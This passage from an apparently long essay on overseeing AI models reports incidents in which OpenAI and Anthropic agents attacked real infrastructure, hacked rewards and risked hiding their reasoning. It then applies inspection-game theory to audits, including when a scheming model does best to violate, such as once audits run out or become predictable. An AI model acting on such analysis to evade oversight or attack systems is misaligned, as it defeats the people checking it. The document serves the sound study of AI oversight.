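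The later repairs were much broader. OpenAI quarantined the main model involved, paused some of its training and began isolating risky work more strictly. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting) whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Serious alerts go straight to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied this incident closely, however, so it is an easier test of the monitoring than a new kind of incident would be.

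OpenAI measured an effect far larger than halving. Its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI already had these protections but had not applied them to the evaluation. Some of the easiest repairs may be to extend a safeguard the developer already trusts to a place it had overlooked.

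Developers can also build new tests from failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier. By then, Anthropic had also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

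Some of Anthropic's repairs reduce the number of attempts rather than their chance of success. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often start looking for ways around the rules. OpenAI's incident supports this, since 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another while attacking Hugging Face came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever answered correctly.

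It is less clear whether such work made the newest models safer. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, so much of the improvement is a recovery from one unusually bad model. Until it analysed the incidents, Anthropic had not been closely tracking one of the main faults, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Anthropic thinks this fault became less common because of training changes it made for other reasons.

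### Reporting failures

In the case of OpenAI's missed warning in May, somebody noticed the failure, but this did not lead to a repair in time. In the model where one failure in ten is noticed, it therefore counts as one of the nine unnoticed failures. Rules about reporting can matter as much as better monitors.

OpenAI announced such rules in September, after another incident, in which its agents filled a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks without saying so. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki did not clearly fit either category.

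OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment cases, and came with reports on six of them. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six working days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders.

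Publishing a failure can also help other developers notice theirs. Anthropic found its own incidents in a search it began because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But the OpenAI framework is voluntary, and its deadlines are useful only after somebody has recognised and flagged a failure.

### Training on caught behaviour

Besides repairing its safeguards, a developer can retrain the model to stop doing what the overseer caught. The main objection is that this training may teach the model to hide its misbehavior. If a monitor's alerts lower the model's reward, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor does not flag, and training reinforces both.

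Anthropic tries not to train on its models' chain of thought because penalising a model for what it writes there could teach it to conceal its actual reasoning, leaving the overseer with a harmless-looking transcript. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites recent work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning.

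A milder version of the problem has already appeared. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environments before resuming training. This kind of repair avoids the objection because it removes the cause of the behaviour without penalising the model for showing it.

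If retraining does teach concealment, repairs become much less effective. In the earlier example, the overseer's repairs left the model with a 32% chance of ever succeeding. Suppose that each round of retraining also halves the share of failures the overseer notices, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. Successes become rarer, but so do repairs, and the model keeps roughly a one-in-six chance of succeeding before the next repair. Because that chance never falls, the model is certain to succeed eventually. On average the fourth repair would come after about 125 attempts, and the model has a 52% chance of succeeding before then. The overseer would see fewer and fewer failures and might well conclude that the retraining was working.

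Developers respond by keeping some of their monitoring out of training. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid rewarding models for evading it. OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*.

A monitor that plays no part in training can help a developer tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has only learned to hide it. Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 of every 10,000 tasks. The developer trains it against monitor A, which flags 80 of the 100 cases. Monitor B, which isn't used in training, flags half of all cases, and its misses are independent of A's. After training, A flags nothing, which alone doesn't show whether the misbehavior has stopped. If the model has stopped doing the things A could see,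 20 cases remain, and B flags about 10 of them. If the model has only learned to hide those things from A, all 100 cases remain, and B still flags about 50.

Some evidence suggests that retraining can change a model's behaviour and not just its appearance. Anthropic created training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It then used scenarios kept out of training to test how much the model tended to explain away evidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers this a mistake. The test scenarios were simulated, though, and a model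 that recognised them as tests might have behaved better than it would elsewhere.

Keeping a monitor separate from training is difficult. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused some of its training runs to use the model's chain of thought, and it has since added technical protections. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident, which affected some of its released models. Even without an accident, a developer that keeps adjusting its training until monitor B reports fewer problems is selecting for models that B does not flag. This selection pressure is weaker than in direct training, because the developer compares a handful of versions rather than millions of individual actions, but it grows each time the developer uses B to choose a version.

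## Random audits: how often to check, and what penalties do

Repairs come after an attempt, but an audit can also prevent one if the model expects to lose something by being caught. Random audits can do this while covering only a fraction of what the model does. The fraction needed depends on what the model stands to gain and lose, and on whether the overseer will keep running audits that find nothing.

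### The rate that deters

Game theorists call this kind of contest an *inspection game*. In the simplest version, a violator decides once whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides whether to check. Breaking the rule gains the violator *g* if nobody checks and costs it *L* if somebody does. Keeping the rule gains and costs it nothing. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, the violator's expected gain from breaking the rule is

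(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*

This is zero when *q* is *g*/(*g* + *L*), and at any higher audit rate the violator does better by behaving. A violator with 1 to gain and 9 to lose will behave if the inspector audits slightly more than 10% of its actions. If it has 9 to gain and 1 to lose, the inspector has to audit more than 90%, which is nearly as much work as checking everything.

Audits also miss things. If an audit catches a violation with probability *d*, the expected gain from breaking the rule becomes *g* − *qd*(*g* + *L*), and the audit rate needed rises to

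*g* / [*d*(*g* + *L*)]

To deter a violator with 1 to gain and 9 to lose, an inspector whose audits catch half of the violations they examine has to audit 20% of actions. If the audits catch only a tenth, the inspector has to audit every action, and if they catch fewer than that, even auditing every action won't deter this violator. In general, no audit rate deters a violator if *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). A violator with 9 to gain and 1 to lose can't be deterred if audits miss more than a tenth of violations.

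False alarms make this worse, because a violator that may be punished even when it behaves has less reason to behave. Suppose the audit that works half the time also wrongly flags 20% of the innocent actions it examines, and each false alarm carries the same penalty of 9. The audit rate needed to deter violations then rises from 20% to 31%.

All of this assumes that a violator loses the gain when caught. If the audit comes after the violator has received the gain, it keeps *g* when caught and incurs a penalty *P*, so perfect audits deter violations only if the audit rate exceeds *g*/*P*. A penalty smaller than the gain then deters nothing, even if the inspector audits everything. This may apply to an overseer that reads a model's records a week later.

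### The paradox of penalties

Suppose an audit costs the overseer 1 unit, an undetected violation does 20 units of harm, and audits are perfect. If the model violates with probability *v*, auditing an action prevents an expected harm of 20*v*, so the audit is worthwhile only if *v* is above 5%.

Both sides can now choose freely. The model gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 if caught. If the model never violated, the overseer would save money by not auditing, and the model would then gain by violating. If the model always violated, the overseer would audit everything, and the model would do better to stop. In the only *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, the overseer audits 10% of actions and the model violates on 5% of them.

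The violation rate here is the cost of an audit divided by the harm it prevents, so the size of the model's penalty doesn't affect it. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99, the overseer audits 1% of actions instead of 10%, and the model still violates on 5%. Slightly more violations go undetected because fewer actions are audited. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate. Less reliable audits raise it, so if an audit works only half the time, the model violates on 10% of actions instead of 5%.

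Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts taking an umbrella when it might rain with speeding when the police might be on patrol. Unlike the rain, the police can respond to what people do, and Tsebelis calls treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applies this reasoning to criminals and the police to argue that penalties don't affect crime. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reaches the same result in two more elaborate models, including one where each side is unsure about the other.

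Critics mostly questioned how widely the result applies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that it holds in some games and fails in others. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*, argue over whether a single round between two players is enough, with Bianco preferring a repeated game. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, report that in laboratory experiments, higher punishment led inspectors to check less, as the equilibrium predicts, but also discouraged offenders more than it predicts.

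The result also fails when the overseer has too few resources to audit at the rate needed for deterrence. A higher penalty can then reduce violations by lowering that rate to one the overseer can meet. If the overseer can audit at most 5% of actions, a model with 1 to gain and 9 to lose will always violate. Raising the penalty above 19 brings the required rate below 5%, and the model then violates on only 5% of actions. Further increases have no effect.

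### Keeping a promise to audit

The overseer does much better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of a field that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, calls this inspector leadership because the inspector moves first and the other side responds.

In the example, the overseer would announce an audit rate just above 10%. The model would then behave, and the overseer would lose only the resources spent on audits.

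| Overseer's policy | Model's loss if caught | Audit rate | Violation rate | Overseer's cost per action, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits everything | 9 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| No commitment | 9 | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| No commitment | 99 | 1% | 5% | 1 |
| Commitment | 9 | Just over 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Commitment | 99 | Just over 1% | 0% | 0.01 |

If the overseer can't commit to an audit rate in advance, it does no better than if it audited every action, because the harm from undetected violations cancels out what it saves by auditing less. Commitment cuts its total loss from audits and violations by 90%. It also makes penalties useful again, since a larger penalty lets the overseer deter violations with fewer audits.

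Once the model behaves, every audit is a waste of money. An overseer under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip some, and a model that foresees this has no reason to behave. The temptation is stronger if the overseer thinks the model is probably harmless. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is scheming. Even if a scheming model violated on every action, an audit costing 1 would prevent an expected harm of only 0.4. The overseer would never audit, so a scheming model could violate freely. Keeping a promise to audit 10% of actions would cost 0.1 per action and, if the model believed the promise, would prevent the expected harm of 0.4.

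One remedy is to delegate auditing to somebody with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) showed that a government that hands control of tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals can do as well as if it could commit fully. An AI developer might similarly pay an outside firm for each audit it completes, with no bonus for finding less to check. But Agarwal and colleagues note that delegation also allows the auditor to collude with those it audits.

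A run of clean audits may mean that the audits are deterring the model, that the model was never scheming, or that the audits are missing every violation. The overseer can test whether the audits still work by planting violations and seeing whether the auditor finds them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result by Rahman that planted violations can keep a monitor honest when checking takes effort and only the monitor knows what it found.

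The model also has to believe the announcement. Developers regularly put models into invented situations, and Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation while they were breaking into real systems. A model with that experience might reasonably doubt an audit rate stated in its instructions. Published records of completed audits would be more convincing, if the model could trust them.

### Why certainty is wasteful

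Economists worked out the case for random audits while studying debt. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes a firm that knows how much its project earned and an investor who can find out only through an audit that uses up resources. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like an ordinary bond. The firm pays a set amount when it has done well, and the investor always audits it when it says it can't pay.

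Townsend then uses a device that both sides trust, such as an urn, to decide at random whether to audit a firm that reports a bad result. Under the fixed rule, a firm that did well but reported a bad result would certainly be caught and could lose everything, so it strictly prefers to tell the truth. The probability of an audit can therefore fall a little below 100% without making a lie worthwhile, and each skipped audit saves its cost. Some random rule must therefore be better than certain verification.

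How far the audit probability can fall depends on the punishment. If the punishment has no upper limit, the probability can get arbitrarily close to zero but not reach it, because a firm that is never audited has no reason to be honest. Agarwal and colleagues cite later models, by Border and Sobel and by Mookherjee and Png, of when audits should be random and depend on what a person reports.

In AI oversight, the equivalent of a report is whatever the model submits, such as a finished program with a description of what it does. The overseer can audit risky submissions at a higher rate than safe ones. Checking every tenth submission would take as much work as checking a random 10%, but a model that could predict the checks could break the rules on the other nine.

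The overseer can also reward a model for passing an audit. If the reward is worth *R* to the model, the rate needed with perfect audits falls to *g*/(*g* + *L* + *R*). For a model with 9 to gain and 1 to lose, a reward of 10 would cut the rate from 90% to 45%. Nobody yet knows what a scheming model would accept as a reward, so for now this calculation is mainly a reason to research that question.

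### Where to put the audits

So far we have assumed that every action is equally worth checking. In practice, a model may work on thousands of tasks, a few of which could let it do serious damage. We can model the choice of which tasks to check as a *Stackelberg security game*, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a probability of protecting each target, and an attacker who has seen those probabilities chooses one target to attack.

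Suppose the overseer can check only one of two tasks. An unchecked violation would gain the model 3 on the first task and 1 on the second, and a check reduces the gain to zero. If the overseer always checks the first task, the model attacks the second and gains 1. If it checks each task half the time, the model attacks the first and gains 1.5 on average. The overseer does best by checking the first task 75% of the time and the second 25%, which leaves the model with an expected gain of 0.75 on either task. The overseer should therefore check the more dangerous task more often, but not so often that the model would gain more by attacking the other.

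*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to oversee AI. US air marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used them to plan patrols, and Kim and colleagues credit the games with saving the US government more than $100 million. They suggest that an AI developer could use the games to decide which human feedback to recheck for tampering before training on it, and which of several models to trust with which task. The developer could also use them to divide its reviewers between fields such as coding, where mistakes may be common but minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but worse.

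This proposal includes no experiments. It models its opponents mainly as people who corrupt training data or write malicious inputs, along with worst-case failures, "rather than attributing agency to the AI model itself". The same calculation would also apply to a scheming model, but the overseer would need to know what the model stood to gain from each target. Kim and colleagues already consider such values hard to estimate for human opponents.

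A policy that holds up when the attacker knows the audit probabilities will probably also hold up when only some of that information leaks. Assuming the probabilities are announced is therefore a cautious basis for planning, even if a real attacker won't know them and the overseer would rather keep them secret.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study audits of people who may exaggerate a claim, such as applicants for a US benefit that excludes anyone with $2,000 or more in countable assets. The agency commits to an audit probability for each kind of claim. Das and colleagues assume that when several responses are equally good for the claimants, the claimants choose the one that is worst for the agency.

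In one worked example, a claimant receives 1 for an honest report and 2 for an exaggerated one, but loses 4 if an audit exposes the lie. Claimants do better by being honest once the agency audits more than a quarter of the higher claims. The agency's payoff is almost 1.88 just above that threshold, where everyone is honest, but only 0.25 exactly at it, where everyone may lie. An overseer that knows a model's gains and losses only roughly should therefore audit well above its best estimate of the threshold, because auditing slightly too little lowers the payoff far more than auditing slightly too much.

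Das and colleagues prove that when the agency commits to its audit rates, higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave it worse off. If the penalty doubles, the agency can save money by halving its audit rates without changing claimants' choices. This result doesn't contradict Tsebelis because it depends on commitment. It also assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the payment a claimant receives, which may not hold for an AI model.

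They found that an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing how many people make each claim, as long as penalties rise no faster in proportion than payments. This result relies on each claimant being too small to affect the totals. Copies of one model may all change their behaviour together, so an overseer may benefit from adjusting its audit rates when their submissions suddenly shift.

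### Training a model and its auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to training. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to have the answer checked. Training rewards the auditor for catching a bad answer and penalises it for each audit and each false alarm. Saying that the solver is "incentivised" to do something means only that training makes the behaviour more likely. The solver doesn't have to know about the rewards.

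The equilibrium has the same structure as Tsebelis's. A larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing, and how often the solver misbehaves depends only on the auditor's rewards:

(cost of an audit + penalty for a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If the auditor gains 10 points for a catch and loses 1 point for each audit, the solver misbehaves 10% of the time. Adding a 2-point penalty for false alarms raises this to 25%, because the auditor becomes less willing to audit. A developer tired of false alarms could easily make the mistake of adding such a penalty.

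Training doesn't necessarily settle at the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. One copy, the solver, could write a program or decline, and the other, the auditor, could write one test meant to expose a bug or decline. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked, counting undetected errors as the worst outcome.

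On held-out problems, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended between 59.8% and 62.2% in three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards and one that trained only the solver. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the share was 56.75%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward runs.

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with adjusted rewards solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward solver. But it mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the held-out problems it had tried to skip, compared with 58% of all held-out problems. Each method had only one main training run, so some of the difference between them could be luck.

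The most useful result for an overseer may be a failure in one of the fixed-reward runs, where the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time midway through. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the paradox, saying correct answers had become common enough that auditing was no longer worthwhile. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end of the run. The rewards gave the auditor 1 point for a catch, deducted 2 for an invalid test and deducted nothing when it declined to test a wrong program. An auditor that wasn't good at writing tests would therefore have learned to decline to test, however often the solver was wrong.

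To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues propose hidden random review. A more reliable judge would examine every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, chosen after the solver and auditor have acted. An auditor could then no longer hide the solver's errors by flagging nothing, and training could penalise it for unflagged errors that the judge finds. Every bad answer would have some chance of being caught, but the solver would still misbehave if the penalty were too small compared with what it gained.

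These experiments concern ordinary programming errors by a small model during training, when each penalty changes the model. After training, an audit changes the model's behaviour only if the model takes the audit into account in its reasoning or the overseer acts on the results.

### A model with little to lose

An audit can deter a scheming model by threatening its later chances to pursue its goal, whereas a fine would not matter to it. The deterrent effect therefore depends on how much the model values those chances. It may value them highly if it expects to run for years in many copies, because catching it once could stop them all. If it expects its developer to replace it next month, it has much less to lose, and audits may not deter it at all.

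The overseer may still be able to reduce what the model expects to gain. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the model and it loses 1 if an audit catches it. If an unaudited attempt has a 9% chance of success, the expected gain is 9, and the overseer has to audit 90% of actions to deter the model. If better safeguards cut the chance of success to 1%, the required audit rate falls to 50%, and at 0.1% it falls to 9%. Safeguards that stop most attempts therefore also make audits a stronger deterrent.

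If the model will make attempts regardless of the audit rate, audits can help only by catching it, but this can still greatly reduce its chance of success. Suppose an audit catches 80% of the attempts it examines, an undetected attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the overseer withdraws the model at the first catch. If the overseer audits 10% of actions, a model that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught has a 19% chance of succeeding. Auditing half of all actions lowers that chance to 3%. The audits still need to be unpredictable, because otherwise the model could save its attempts for actions that nobody will check.

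## Few inspections over many periods

An overseer that audits a fixed share of a model's actions can continue as long as it can pay for the audits. Many inspectors instead have a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. Each inspection leaves fewer for later, so a violator that can count them may prefer to wait. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s. Their solution gives the probability with which the inspector should inspect at each point, which does not depend on how many violations the inspector has already missed.

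### A problem from arms control

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers treaties that let an inspector examine only a fixed number of items or events. The items might come off an assembly line whose military output the treaty limits, and the events might be earth tremors, any of which could be a secret nuclear test. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a first phase of such research from 1961 to 1968, mostly about a nuclear test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then shifted attention to accounting for nuclear material, where inspectors also have to allow for measurement errors.

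Dresher's game has a fixed number of periods. In each one, the inspector decides whether to use an inspection while the violator decides whether to violate. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period but never an earlier one. The violator sees every inspection, as factory staff would if inspectors arrived at the gate.

Dresher solved the game for a violator that wants to violate once and for one that wants to violate as often as possible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), an early version of which appeared in 1991, solves the cases in between. Its game has *n* periods, *m* inspections and up to *k* intended violations, at most one per period. The first caught violation ends the game. The violator keeps what it has already gained but loses *b* times what it would have gained had the caught violation succeeded, where *b* is called the penalty factor.

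### One period at a time

The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. The violator gets 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it is caught. If the inspector inspects in the first period, a violator that waited can safely violate in the second. If not, the inspector will inspect in the second period, so a violator that waited will do nothing.

Let *q* be the chance that the inspector inspects in the first period. On average, the violator gains (1 − *q*) − *q* by violating at once and *q* by waiting. The two are equal when *q* is one third, and the violator's expected gain is then one third either way. At any other *q*, one of the two options would gain it more than one third.

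Longer games repeat this choice. Write *V*(*n*, *m*, *k*) for the violator's expected gain when *n* periods, *m* inspections and *k* intended violations remain. If each success is worth 1, the violator's gain from the current period onwards is:

| | Violator complies | Violator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | *V*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1, *k*) | −*b*, and the game ends |
| Inspector does not inspect | *V*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k*) | 1 + *V*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k* − 1) |

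The recursion stops in two cases. If no inspections are left, the violator succeeds in every remaining period until it has carried out all *k* violations. If there are at least as many inspections left as periods, the inspector can inspect every time, so the violator complies and gains nothing.

In between, each side loses by being predictable. The inspector wants to inspect only if the violator will violate, and the violator wants to violate only if the inspector will stay away. Both therefore choose at random, with probabilities that make the other side indifferent between its two options.

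### The solution

Let C(*n*, *m*) be the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. The solution uses two sums:

*s*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)

*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) + C(*n* − 2, *m*) + … + C(*n* − *k*, *m*)

The value of the game to the inspector is −*t*/*s*, so the violator's expected gain is *t*/*s*. In the first period, the inspector should inspect with probability

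*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

After each period, the inspector applies the same formula to the remaining periods and inspections. Since *k* does not appear in *s*, the number of intended violations does not affect when the inspector should inspect.

Take ten periods, two inspections and a penalty factor of 1. Then *s*(10, 2) is 1 + 10 + 45, or 56, and *s*(9, 1) is 10, so the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 10/56, about 18%. The violator's behaviour does depend on *k*:

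| Intended violations | Chance of inspection in period 1 | Chance of violation in period 1 | Violator's expected gain | Gain added by the last violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 18% | 14% | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 18% | 19% | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 18% | 23% | 1.79 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 18% | 32% | 2.14 | 0.02 |

A violator that violates in every period from the start shows why each further violation adds less. This strategy does as well as any other, because the inspector has made the violator indifferent between them. The first violation succeeds with probability 46/56 and fails with probability 10/56, for an average gain of 36/56, or 0.64. The second can happen only if the first succeeded. Counting from the start of the game, it succeeds with probability 37/56 and ends the game with probability 9/56, so it adds 0.50. The eighth succeeds with probability 4/56 and ends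 the game with probability 3/56, so it adds about 0.02.

Later violations are worth less partly because the violator may never reach them. They also become riskier, since two unused inspections have fewer periods left to cover. If the inspector still has both inspections when the eighth period begins, it has a 43% chance of inspecting in that period. If it doesn't, it is certain to inspect in both the ninth and the tenth. A violator therefore gains nothing from planning more than eight violations.

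More inspections help most against a persistent violator. Adding a third inspection lowers a violator's expected gain from 0.64 to 0.48 if it intends one violation, and from 2.14 to 1.19 if it violates as often as it can. With five inspections, the expected gains are 0.20 and 0.33.

The rewards need not be equal. Von Stengel gives the example of a state that steals nuclear material in stages and benefits most when it has enough for a bomb. Multiplying each term of *t* by the reward for that violation accounts for this. The thief's expected gain in the ten-period game is 0.38 if only the third theft has any value, and 0.02 if only the eighth does. A few inspections can therefore prevent harm that requires many successful violations much more easily than harm that requires one, provided that being caught once ends the whole project.

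### Why missed violations do not matter

An inspector that skips a period usually cannot know what happened in it, so it may not know how many violations the violator has left. A violator with one left is in a different position from a violator with seven left, but Dresher's two cases hinted that the inspector's ignorance might not matter, because the inspection probabilities were the same in both. Dresher never calculated those probabilities. Von Stengel suggests that he would probably have noticed the match if he had.

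Some algebra shows what is going on. Suppose the violator has one violation left. If it violates now, its expected gain is

[*s*(*n* − 1, *m*) − *b* × *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)] / *s*(*n*, *m*)

The bracket simplifies to C(*n* − 1, *m*), because all the other terms cancel. If the violator waits one period, its expected gain is

[C(*n* − 2, *m* − 1) + C(*n* − 2, *m*)] / *s*(*n*, *m*)

These are equal by Pascal's rule, under which each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. With several violations left, the same addition works separately for each term of *t*. Delaying the whole plan by a period therefore neither helps nor hurts the violator, however many violations the plan contains, and an inspector that wants the violator to be indifferent can ignore that number.

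The violator does gain some freedom from the inspector's ignorance. With three periods, one inspection and two intended violations, it violates in the first period with probability 5/12. If the inspector did not inspect in that period, the violator can violate in the second with probability 1/3, whether or not it has already violated. Alternatively, it can do nothing if it has already violated and violate with probability 4/7 if it has not. From the inspector's point of view, the chance of a violation in the second period is 1/3 under both plans, and the violator's expected gain is the same.

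Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. If being caught also meant handing back all earlier gains, for instance, a violator who had already gained a lot would be more cautious than one just starting out, and the inspector would want to know which it faced.

This is the most attractive part of the theory for AI oversight, because an overseer rarely knows a model's attempt budget or how many attempts have gone undetected. Under these assumptions, the overseer could plan its inspections without knowing either.

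### Announcing the schedule

Maschler (1966), in *A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game*, added commitment to Dresher's game. A randomizing device that the violator can verify, such as a roulette wheel, decides whether each inspection takes place. Von Stengel extends this to *k* violations. The inspector announces the same probabilities as before, but the violator now acts legally as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, it violates in every period until it has carried out all *k* violations or time runs out.

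In the ten-period example, there is a 64% chance that the second inspection comes before the final period, leaving the violator at least one free period. On average, it leaves 2.14 free periods. These figures equal the violator's expected gains for one and eight intended violations respectively, so the violator is no worse off than before. The inspector is better off if a caught violation still counts as a failure, as it would under a disarmament treaty. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a successful one. Commitment then cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.89 to 0.64 against one intended violation, and from 2.98 to 2.14 against eight.

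In the one-shot game, a violator with as much to lose as to gain behaves only if the inspector audits at least half of its actions. Here an 18% chance of inspection is enough, because the violator can wait for the inspections to run out. The inspections therefore postpone the violation, and they prevent it only if the game ends before they run out.

Postponing misbehavior can still help an AI developer that uses the time to improve its safeguards or replace the model. But if an overseer has a fixed number of audits and the model can tell when they have run out, the overseer should expect the model to misbehave at that point.

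### When a catch does not end the game

Ending the game at the first catch makes a large difference when the violator has many attempts. The clearest comparison is with Sakaguchi's *A Sequential Game of Multi-opportunity Infiltration* (1994), in which the violator pays a penalty for each catch and carries on. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, set out this model alongside von Stengel's and an earlier one by Sakaguchi from 1977, where the violator has to carry out all its violations whatever happens. With ten periods, two inspections and equal stakes, the violator's expected gains are:

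| Model | 1 violation | 2 violations | 8 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First catch ends the game (von Stengel) | 0.64 | 1.14 | 2.14 |
| Play continues, violations optional (Sakaguchi, 1994) | 0.64 | 1.29 | 5.14 |
| Play continues, violations compulsory (Sakaguchi, 1977) | 0.60 | 1.20 | 4.80 |

If play continues after a catch, the violator's expected gain is proportional to the number of violations it intends, because an earlier catch cannot prevent a later violation. Stopping the violator at the first catch makes no difference if it intends only one violation, but removes more than half of its expected gain if it intends eight. If a monitor blocks a harmful action but lets the agent continue, the second or third row of the table describes the AI overseer's situation.

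The proportional result in Sakaguchi's 1994 model depends on what happens when the violator has as many violations left as periods, which he left unspecified. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, show that the result holds under one assumption about this case, then propose another that they find more natural. In their example, a company has truckloads of toxic waste. It can dump one truckload a day in the river, paying a fine each time an inspector catches it, or pay less than the fine to dispose of a truckload legally. At the end, it has to pay for the legal disposal of whatever is left.

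Ferguson and Melolidakis solve this version for a company that could dump a truckload every day. If legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, the inspector should inspect with probability one half each day until its inspections run out, unless it has enough left to cover every remaining day. An inspector with one inspection and twenty days would therefore use it on the first day half the time. They point out that this goes against the usual advice to keep a threat in reserve.

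The company loses an opportunity each day it doesn't dump, so it has no reason to wait, and the inspector has no reason to save inspections for later. Each day is therefore a separate one-shot game, in which the audit rate for equal stakes is one half. With two inspections and ten days, the inspector will typically run out after about four days. On the scale of the table above, the company's expected gain is about 6.02, hardly more than the 6 it would get by dumping every day and being caught twice. Two inspections therefore achieve very little when the violator can act every day and nobody ever stops it.

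The compulsory version has the simplest solution. The inspector chooses its inspection days at random, with every possible set equally likely, and the violator chooses its violation days the same way. In *Games with Finite Resources*, Ferguson and Melolidakis derive this from Gale's 1957 theorem about games in which each side must use each of its resources exactly once. Both sides can play their resources in a random order and ignore what they learn along the way, even if the inspector's agents differ in ability and the violator's shipments differ in value. Watching the inspections therefore helps the violator only when it can choose not to act.

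In a related model by Hohzaki (2011), which Avenhaus and Krieger also describe, a smuggler can divide contraband into portions and send them on different days. If the chance of detection is the same for any amount, the smuggler does best to send everything at once. An overseer whose checks work equally well on large and small violations should therefore prepare for a single large violation.

### Missed violations and hidden inspections

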